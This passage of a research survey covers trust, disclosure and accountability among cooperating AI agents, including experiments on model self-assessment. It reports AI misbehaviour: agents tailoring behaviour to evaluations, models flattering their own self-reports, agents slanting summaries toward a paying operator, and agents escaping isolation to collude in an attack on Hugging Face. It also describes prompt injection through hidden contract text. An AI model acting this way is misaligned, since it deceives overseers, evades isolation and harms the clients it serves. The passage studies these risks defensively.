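If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and one that dies scores nothing.

The model under test plays A, B and C. D follows a script, so Chen can decide when its answers are wrong. The other agents are never told when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer.

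Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so Chen compared each one with a copy that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. If the version with memory checked less than its copy, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game for games in which D was right.

| Model | Memoryless copy | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
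|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed.

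These totals cover checks on the whole team. Only about 7% of the checks by GPT-5.1's memoryless copy concerned D, so more than 90% of the fall in that model's checks came from A, B and C checking one another less. The experiment therefore largely measures growing confidence in a team made up mostly of copies of the same model.

The models resumed some of their checking when D failed. In one condition, D was right for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth. Opus averaged 2.51 checks in that condition, up from 1.33 with a flawless D, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, up from 2.20. After a single failure in the first game, four of the six models checked more than they did with a flawless D, but Sonnet's average did not change. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless copy, even though D was right in the ten games after that failure.

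The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, compared with 3%. For both Claude models, D's share stayed near 25%, an even split across the four puzzles, so they checked D about as often as each teammate that had never made a mistake.

Trust took longer to recover than to form. Models began checking a flawless D less within a few games, but when D had failed, most were still checking it more than that at the end of an eleven-game run. The spacing of the failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's checks and 53% of Opus's went to D. When it failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were only 24% and 37%, although the second failure was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story from game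 to game, and that two failures in a row are easier to summarize as "D is unreliable" than two that are spaced apart.

That finding is more about where suspicion was directed than how much there was. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game after the clustered failures and 2.11 after the scattered ones, and Opus's totals were almost as close.

A good record before the failures helped D with some models and hurt it with others. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three good games, and 55% if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 did the opposite, aiming 92% of its checks at D when the good games came first and 82% when the failures did. The later failures were more recent, which may explain some of GPT-5.1's reaction.

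Never trusting anyone led to worse results. Across the conditions in which D failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and its agents survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had volunteered a password. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition and Flash the lowest, but the ranking of the other models varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but fell to second-last when D failed twice at the start.

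This result is partly due to the rules of the game. An agent dies in every round of delay, and the score is the number of unspent coins. A team with a week to review a contract would lose much less by being cautious.

The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each pattern of failure. Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive and limits every claim to the six releases tested. The puzzles were easy arithmetic, and D followed its script whatever the others did. Because D never told its teammates anything about its reliability, the experiment shows that a record can change how much agents rely on a teammate without any disclosure, but it does not test whether a record or disclosure works better.

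### What accountability adds

Many agents in use resemble Chen's memoryless copies. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, observe that most current agent systems treat each interaction as if it were the first and keep no memory of how others performed. Such systems have no basis for trust or reputation.

A record also needs a lasting name. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose giving every agent and human participant a decentralised identifier, a name whose holder proves control of it with a cryptographic key rather than through a central registry. The holder signs all its messages with that key. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, discuss credentials that could also list an agent's owner or developer, model version and main training data. They warn that such trails of authorship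 could aid surveillance.

Tomašev and colleagues then hold each agent responsible for the work it passes to another. In the contract case, a summarising agent that passes the cross-references to a third agent has to check that agent's work and obtain signed proof of it. The planner checks both the summary and whether the summarising agent checked the third agent's work properly. If bad cross-references cost the client money, the planner claims against the summarising agent, which can then claim against the third.

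In a long chain of delegation, the person who started the job may not know who is doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". An agent at a set point in the chain must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for new authority.

They also want the agent that takes a job to put up a deposit. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period by putting up a matching deposit. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If somebody discovers an error after the period ends, the client can no longer claim the deposit, but the agent's reputation still suffers.

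Unlike O'Neill's attack on deception, these rules cover honest mistakes, since an agent that sincerely overrates itself still loses its deposit. They also give the summarising agent a reason to check whether the third agent is any good. But somebody has to notice the error, and a company or a person has to put up the money, since an agent has nothing of its own to lose. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding a human expert to the chain just to take the blame, without real control over the outcome. Their framework is a design that has not been tested.

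Records can be manipulated too. An agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs, and a competitor can damage one by reporting failures that never happened. O'Neill described the first problem in public services, where ranking schools by exam results gives a school reason to choose the board with the easiest exams. Tomašev and colleagues would replace a single reputation score with separate signed credentials for particular skills, so that success with two-page contracts would not count as evidence of skill with two-hundred-page ones. O'Neill would have independent people with enough time and experience judge the work itself. Her remedy is probably sounder, but it is too expensive for a 90-cent summary.

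### Where a record runs out

A new agent has no record, so Tomašev and colleagues would at first set low limits on the value of its transactions and require oversight, then relax both as it proves itself. It is hard to decide how long this probation should last. If it is short, a bad agent can ruin its name, register another and start again, but a long probation holds back honest newcomers. Early bad luck can also have lasting effects, as it did for D with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

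Disclosure is most useful in this case because the caller has little else to go on. If the agent's credential names its owner, the caller can check the owner's record with earlier agents. Test results can also shorten the probation if they are published with the test conditions.

When a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the caller's long record describes the old model. Suppose the old model almost never made mistakes, the new one gets 20% of its summaries wrong, and the caller now checks a quarter of them. The caller has a 5% chance of catching an error on any one job, so it will take 20 jobs on average to catch the first one. By then it will have accepted about three bad summaries, and it might still put the error it caught down to bad luck.

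If the provider announced the change, the caller could go back to checking everything, but the provider may not announce it, so the caller is better off with something it can verify. Tomašev and colleagues describe secure hardware that can prove to a client that the correct, unmodified code is running. Dignum and Dignum stress, however, that a language model's past results do not guarantee its future ones, so even an unchanged model offers no certainty. An assistant that booked sensible conference flights last time may choose a return flight on the morning of the conference's last day because it is on sale.

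A clean record is weak evidence that an agent will not cause a rare disaster. An agent that destroys a client's files once in 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 jobs without incident. From those 1,000 clean jobs, a caller can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Liability also gives too little protection if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or if money cannot repair it. Tomašev and colleagues want the agent to get a person's explicit confirmation before taking actions that nobody can undo.

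The provider can detect this failure more easily than any single caller, because it sees failures across all its customers. After 50,000 jobs, it has probably seen this failure about five times. If it discloses the failure and the conditions that trigger it, callers can avoid those conditions before they suffer a disaster themselves. They can also test for the weakness deliberately and learn far more than they would from another thousand routine successes.

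The hardest case for this view is an agent that behaves well until the stakes rise, because it builds a good record in order to exploit it. In the model by Han and colleagues, the patient defectors became by far the most common players when the stakes were very high and the interactions fairly short, at about 20 rounds. At those stakes, one betrayal gained more than cooperating for the remaining rounds would have. An agent can behave this way even if its operator is honest. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

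A caller can limit an agent's temptation to cheat by keeping the possible gain from cheating on each job below what the agent would expect to lose. Suppose an agent's reputation is worth $5,000 in future fees and it has put up a $2,000 deposit. If cheating is always caught, the agent has no financial reason to cheat on a job where it could gain less than $7,000. If cheating is caught only half the time, the safe limit drops to $3,500. Even a long record of small jobs therefore does not justify giving the agent a very large one.

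A stated goal doesn't help here, because the patient defector would state the same goal as a loyal agent. Facts about incentives that others can check are more useful, such as who pays the operator and whether it also works for the other side of the contract. The caller has reason to keep its own rule for checking private. Han and colleagues assume that the defector knows exactly when its partner relaxes, which they call the worst case for cooperation, and they advise trusting players to keep that information private.

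## The view that some information should be withheld

The fifth view holds that a caller's checking schedule is only one of many things worth keeping private. A counterparty can use what it learns to negotiate better terms for itself, and an attacker can exploit a disclosed weakness. AI agents that are open with one another may also work together against the people they serve.

### What a buyer loses by naming its limit

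Suppose one agent sells a software licence that costs its owner $40 to provide, and another agent wants to buy it for a client. The licence is worth between $40 and $100 to the client, with every value in that range equally likely. The seller names one price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it.

A seller that does not know the client's value must weigh a higher price against a lower chance of a sale. At a price *p*, it gains *p* − 40 with probability (100 − *p*)/60, so its average gain is highest at a price of 70. It then gains 30 half the time, or 15 on average. Clients with values above 70 gain 15 on average and the others gain nothing, so the average gain across all clients is 7.5.

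If the buyer discloses the exact value, the seller charges exactly that. Every sale goes through, so the seller gains 30 on average and the buyer gains 0. Disclosure raises the total gain from 22.5 to 30, because clients with values between 40 and 70 now get the licence. But the seller takes all 30, including what the buyer used to gain.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this one, where the party that sets the terms would use the other party's private information to leave that party no better off than if it had walked away. Unravelling, in which others infer from an agent's silence that it is weak, need not start here. A client that values the licence at 60 gains nothing by proving it, because the price then falls from 70 to 60, which is still all the licence is worth to the client.

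Hiding everything is wasteful too, and a vaguer disclosure can help both sides. Suppose the buyer can prove that its value is below 70, perhaps with a spending limit signed by the client's bank, without revealing the exact value. A seller shown this proof charges 55, its best price for values between 40 and 70. A seller shown no proof concludes that the value is at least 70 and charges 70. Clients with values between 55 and 70 now gain from buying, and nobody pays more than before.

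This depends on how the seller interprets a vague disclosure. If the seller always assumes the highest value that the disclosure allows, it will charge 70 to a buyer that proves its value is below 70, and 100 to one that proves nothing. No buyer then gains anything. *From Design to Disclosure* likewise finds that, in some equilibria, a party with evidence it can disclose may do worse than if it had none.

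### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

The buyer could safely reveal its exact value if the seller had first committed to a fair price. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how programs that read each other's code could arrange this.

1. Each program checks whether the others would disclose their own information and follow an agreed plan.
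2. If they all would, the programs share their information and carry out the plan.
3. If one would not, the others tell it nothing and act to keep its payoff low.

In the licence example, the plan could be a pricing rule. The seller's program commits to charging 70 if the client values the licence at 70 or more, and otherwise the midpoint between 40 and the client's value. A client who values the licence at 60 then pays 50. The buyer's program discloses the client's value only after it finds this rule in the seller's program.

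| What the seller learns | Price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 15 | 7.5 |
| The exact value, with no commitment | The client's value | 30 | 0 |
| Only whether the value is below 70 | 55 or 70 | 18.75 | 9.4 |
| The exact value, after committing to the rule | The midpoint, up to a value of 70, then 70 | 18.75 | 11.25 |

The seller would prefer to learn the exact value for free, but if the buyer refuses to disclose it, committing to the rule is better than guessing. The buyer must also be unable to lie, or a client with a value of 90 would claim 50 and pay 45. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that players can verify whatever the others disclose. They then prove that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player would expect when the others punish them. These equilibria include outcomes that waste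 nothing.

In their main example, country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would find out which. Suppose country 1 gains two points from a surprise attack on the right place and loses three from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose half a point on average by guessing, so it does not attack, but after an inspection it certainly would. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspectors. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory and the two go to war. Conditional disclosure would let country 2 admit inspectors only after country 1 had committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone.

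To keep the programs from waiting for each other forever, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's idea of having programs occasionally cooperate unconditionally, which makes a program slightly exploitable. If a program does this with a probability of 1%, a player who deviates can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff. At 5%, the limit is about 11%.

In practice, the buyer's code might contain the number the buyer wants to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment. It would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's program had withheld. They accept that present AI systems and human institutions lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also doubts that revealing strategies or source code is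 practical. Even if it were practical, the buyer's program might accept only a different, equally fair pricing rule, and then neither side would disclose anything.

### Telling the provider before the public

A price limit is useful mainly to one seller, but anyone who wants to do harm can use a security weakness. Suppose a researcher finds that the contract-summarising agent obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads. If she publishes this immediately, the other side's lawyers can plant instructions before the provider fixes the problem. If she tells nobody, the agent stays vulnerable and its clients keep relying on it.

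Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the security profession's usual compromise. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides it into six phases, which would apply to the summarising agent as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The researcher finds the weakness.
2. **Reporting.** She tells the provider, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the provider does not answer.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The provider reproduces the problem and decides how urgent it is.
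4. **Remediation.** The provider develops and tests a fix, or a workaround such as removing hidden text from contracts before the agent reads them.
5. **Public awareness.** The provider and the researcher publish the weakness together with the fix.
6. **Deployment.** The companies that run the agent install the fix.

Before the fifth phase, the participants often agree to an embargo, a period in which they keep the weakness secret. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and the embargo lasts longer. If each party had a 1% chance of leaking in any week, the chance of a leak would be 11% for three parties over four weeks and 70% for ten parties over twelve weeks. Evidence that attackers are already using the weakness is a strong reason to publish sooner.

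Flaws in general-purpose AI models fit this process less well. The provider may rent its model from a developer that supplies thousands of other companies, and the same hidden instruction may work on rival models too. Many more parties then need to know about the flaw, which makes a leak more likely. It is also harder to tell when the flaw is fixed. Retraining can make a model less likely to obey hidden instructions without ruling out that it will, so the researcher may never be sure that it is safe to publish.

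Some flaws don't call for an embargo, because they can cause harm even if no outside attacker learns of them. For example, an agent might slant its summaries towards whoever pays its operator. Secrecy would protect only the provider, while clients who knew could stop using the agent.

### When anyone with a language model can find the flaw

An embargo works only if attackers are unlikely to find the weakness themselves, and language models have made such discoveries much easier. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley (2026), an open-source maintainer, started a mailing-list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. His projects were receiving a flood of reports from researchers who used language models to look for weaknesses, and he described the projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" even though they already limited embargoes to 90 days. He was tempted to assume that others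 could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret.

In the same discussion, Alan Coopersmith (2026) noted that other maintainers facing similar floods, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) pointed to an issue that several groups using language models had reported while the first report was still under embargo. He concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with language models and fix them in public as quickly as possible.

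A simple calculation supports part of his argument. If attackers have a 0.5% chance per day of finding a weakness, there is an 86% chance that they will not find it during a 30-day embargo. If their chance is 10% per day, that figure falls to 4%, and clients spend the month unaware of a danger that attackers probably know about.

Bachmeyer is right that one attacker who knows of a vulnerability is enough to put users at risk, but the harm also depends on how many attackers know. A public fix informs attackers who would never have looked for the vulnerability, and any of them can exploit it against users who have not installed the fix. His advice therefore works best where users update quickly. Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, sees both writing and installing fixes as bottlenecks. It reports that by 22 May 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found 23,019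 candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. The other candidates may include false alarms and duplicates, so these figures do not show how many real vulnerabilities remain unfixed.

Governments have responded by adding capacity to coordinated disclosure rather than abandoning it. In July 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), five agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands told software makers to publish a disclosure policy and include safe-harbour language to reassure researchers who report flaws. The White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks AI-assisted reports and removes duplicates, but does not replace existing disclosure programmes. This could save maintainers from reading duplicate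 reports, but a central store of unfixed vulnerabilities would be an attractive target for attackers.

### Inspections that show too much

An inspection can expose weaknesses unrelated to what the inspectors came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms.

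Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they would catch at least 60% of violations, but inspections that catch more than 50% also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection would work. If a new method let inspectors catch up to 80% without learning anything dangerous, any level from 60% to 80% would work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying.

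They support the theory with three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, which took years to build, so nobody needed inspections. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspections, and Britain objected to these partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

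In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The final treaty on intermediate-range missiles still allowed intrusive inspections, but with better protection for secrets. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

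In Iraq, the two sides never found a solution. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, reasoning as callers do when they treat an agent's silence as a bad sign. The officials were wrong because Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out, which was Saddam's security.

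The Iraq case is open to dispute. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, based on another scholar's research. They also chose widely differing cases rather than a random sample of negotiations, so the cases show that the trade-off can block agreements in very different settings but are weaker evidence that it is usually the main obstacle.

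Better technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools for verifying an agreement can also improve espionage, and an article in War on the Rocks applies this trade-off to agreements on AI. The article adds that some arms agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity, whereas a state that expects an AI race to end in a lasting monopoly may have less reason to hold back.

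A client who wants to audit the summarising agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because an auditor with full access to the provider's systems might also see other clients' contracts. In an approach similar to the missile sensor, the auditor could instead send in test contracts with planted instructions and report only how many of those instructions the agent obeyed.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a neutral monitor that both sides trust to be impartial and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so Iraq had grounds to doubt that any monitor would keep its secrets.

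### Agents that are open only with each other

Programs that can read each other can cooperate more easily, including against people. Suppose a second agent offers the same software licence and also has a cost of 40. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches 40, and the buyer gains 30 on average. If they can read each other's programs, each can commit to charging 70 as long as the other does. The sellers then share an average gain of 15, and the buyer's average gain falls to 7.5.

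AI systems can also cooperate in this way despite people's attempts to prevent it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators later obtained the messages, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

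One response is to keep agents apart so that they cannot share information. This also prevents useful cooperation, such as two companies' agents checking each other's contract summaries, and it fails if the agents find a way around the barrier. Another is to let agents communicate only through channels that people can read. This gives people and agents more equal access to information, but only if somebody has time to read the messages and can understand them. Agents that exchange thousands of messages may develop shorthand that an outsider cannot follow, even if they are not trying to hide anything.

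### Who learns it, when and in what form

People who share information about a weakness can choose who receives which part. The provider of the summarising agent needs the exact text that triggers the flaw. Its clients only need a warning not to use the agent on documents from the other side, though attackers could learn where to look even from that. If they have a language model that can search for the flaw, the warning may be enough for them to find it, so the provider should have a workaround ready before it warns anyone. Some laws similarly direct information to a particular recipient, by requiring companies to report incidents to an authority.

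A company can also prove that it knows about a weakness before it reveals the details. According to the software company Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, Anthropic had more than 99% of Mythos Preview's findings under embargo but had published a hash for them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and in practice nobody can find a different text that produces the same one. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text since it published the hash. The hash does not show whether the finding is correct or how serious it is. It also does not force Anthropic to publish the finding, so an embargo still needs an end date.

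People who hold information may call it dangerous when it is only embarrassing. In the missile negotiations, the Soviet military resisted inspections on security grounds. Soviet political leaders eventually decided that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and dropped their opposition to inspections.

An outsider who sees everything can check such claims without publishing the secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this. They admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

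## Whether AI systems can report their own abilities and aims accurately

An agent's disclosures, whether on a card, in a confidence figure or in a stated plan, can be wrong because the agent has inaccurate information about itself or because it misreports accurate information. Researchers have looked for both problems by comparing models' self-reports with their behavior.

### Calibration and discrimination

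Two agents each summarise ten contracts and get six right. Agent A gives 60% confidence to every summary. Agent B gives 99% to the six right ones and 95% to the four wrong ones. Under the earlier reliance rule, with a loss of 100 for accepting a wrong summary and 10 for a check, a user should check any summary given less than 90% confidence.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 97.4% |
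| Summaries that are right | 60% | 60% |
| User's cost, taking the figures at face value | 100 | 400 |
| User's cost, knowing how past figures turned out | 100 | 40 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. A is perfectly calibrated, and B is badly overconfident. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and B scores 1, a perfect score.

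A user who believes B's figures accepts all ten summaries, including the four with errors. A user who has kept records of B's accuracy knows that a figure of 95% is a warning and checks only those four. Records don't help with A, because it gives the same figures for good and bad work. Overconfidence is therefore the easier fault of the two for an outsider to correct.

### Predicting success at a task

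Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which on average required changes to 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The estimate before the work was based on the task description and the existing code, and the one afterwards was based on the finished repair.

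| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap, predicting 77% success and achieving 22%. Its estimates before starting the work averaged 99%. The models' estimates also did a poor job of separating successful repairs from failed ones, so correcting the averages would still leave a caller with little idea which repairs to check.

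The models were slightly better at distinguishing repairs that would work from those that would fail before they had seen the repair than after. With 100 tasks the difference could be chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy repair, the reviewing copy estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

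Claude's estimates during the work were no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly further on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, at about twice the cost per review. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates did better. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad repairs, which would help a caller more, though again the difference could be chance. Asking a second model may not help much. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction in 87% of cases about whether a repair would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

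In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although successive Claude models did improve.

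The researchers then ran trials in which failure cost money. In each trial, a model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and earned $1 for success or lost $1 for failure on each offer it accepted. It could solve about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at nearly the same rate and earned almost nothing.

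Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better mainly by becoming more cautious, since it hardly improved at telling tasks it could do from tasks it could not. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, so the problem was the estimates. A caller that lets agents turn down work can therefore expect some of them to respond to failure, but they may not turn down the right jobs.

Barkan and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer repairs, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The two experiments used different models and asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. The confidence an agent reports may depend on how someone asks about it as well as on how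 the work is going.

The tools an agent uses can also affect how confident it is when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's confidence in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, this confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search tool. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after training with a tool for running code. Code that fails produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. Summarising a contract is more like searching, because nothing in the task shows the agent that it has confused the two parties.

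All these models are older than the best current ones. Later models probably succeed more often, which reduces measured overconfidence even if self-assessment has not improved. For example, an agent that always predicts a 95% chance of success is overconfident by 73 points if it succeeds 22% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 95% of the time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, describes the findings as conflicting.

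### Whether training improves self-assessment

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched those results.

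The score for these decisions runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to attempting and delegating, so a model cannot score well by always attempting. On mathematics, the six models scored 0.49 to 0.74 before training and 0.75 to 0.89 afterwards. On science, they scored 0.42 to 0.55 before training and 0.57 to 0.69 afterwards.

Training can also change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. When trained to imitate the correct decision labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so their self-assessments described abilities they no longer had. Reinforcement learning left performance roughly unchanged.

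Some of the gain carried over to new subjects. Two models trained only on mathematics or science then assessed themselves on 722 programming problems. Before training, both had chosen to attempt every problem. The smaller model's score rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64, and the larger one's from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. The weakest transfer was from mathematics to science in the larger model, where the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.51.

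A model could do this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To test that explanation, Yang and colleagues compared the model's decisions with an unrelated model's success rates. The decisions tracked the model's own success much more closely, so the training had taught it something about its own abilities.

The gain is useful in practice. A small model answered 69% of mathematics questions correctly on its own. When it passed some questions to a much larger model, accuracy was 80% if the small model chose which ones to pass on and 72% if they were chosen at random.

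However, the mathematics labels counted a question as solvable if even one of five attempts was right, which is a lenient standard when a caller will receive only one answer. The training also needs questions with known answers. Assembling these for indemnification clauses would require paying lawyers to write correct summaries.

Calibration training for agents with search tools also looks promising. Xuan and colleagues rewarded small models for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. This reduced calibration error by up to 68%, and the improvement held when the models switched from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

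### What an agent's aim can mean

People who ask what an agent is trying to do may mean its stated plan, its written reasoning, its instructions or the objective its behaviour serves. For the summarising agent, these could all differ.

| | In the contract case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | "Extract the clauses, then summarise them" | A later decision to delegate part of the work |
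| Written reasoning | Text the model generates before the summary, weighing which clauses matter | An influence that never appears in the text |
| Instruction | A confidential request from the operator to favour one party | Tendencies the model acquired in training |
| Objective its behaviour serves | Summaries that keep favouring whoever pays the operator | Cases nobody has observed yet |

An agent could follow its stated plan and quote its instructions accurately but still slant its summaries, because training had rewarded summaries that pleased the reader. An observer could detect this only by working out the objective the agent's behaviour serves, which is the hardest of the four to find out because the observer has to infer it from many cases.

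### Asking a model how it would behave

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' descriptions of their own conduct with their measured conduct on nine tests, including tests of discrimination, misuse of tools and lying under pressure. In one test, a user objected to a model's correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned those answers in each school or university subject, and asked the model to predict those rates.

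The researchers compared the model's own predictions with other forecasts of the same behaviour. A correlation of 1 means a forecast tracks the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means it does not track them at all.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
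| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers contained some information, but little of it was specific to the model answering. Asking a model about AI agents in general was as informative as asking it about itself, and other models' self-descriptions were at least as informative about a model as its own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants' behavior from text about such assistants.

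On tests where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This was the one consistent effect of asking about the model itself. If agent cards had a conduct field that agents filled in themselves, the agents would probably give a fair guess about AI assistants, adjusted to make themselves look better.

Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the most capable models' self-reports were better by 0.02, with a margin of error from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better. Giving models their own past results helped, but an outside model given the same results made better predictions (0.28 against 0.19). This suggests giving a caller the agent's past results rather than asking the agent to interpret them.

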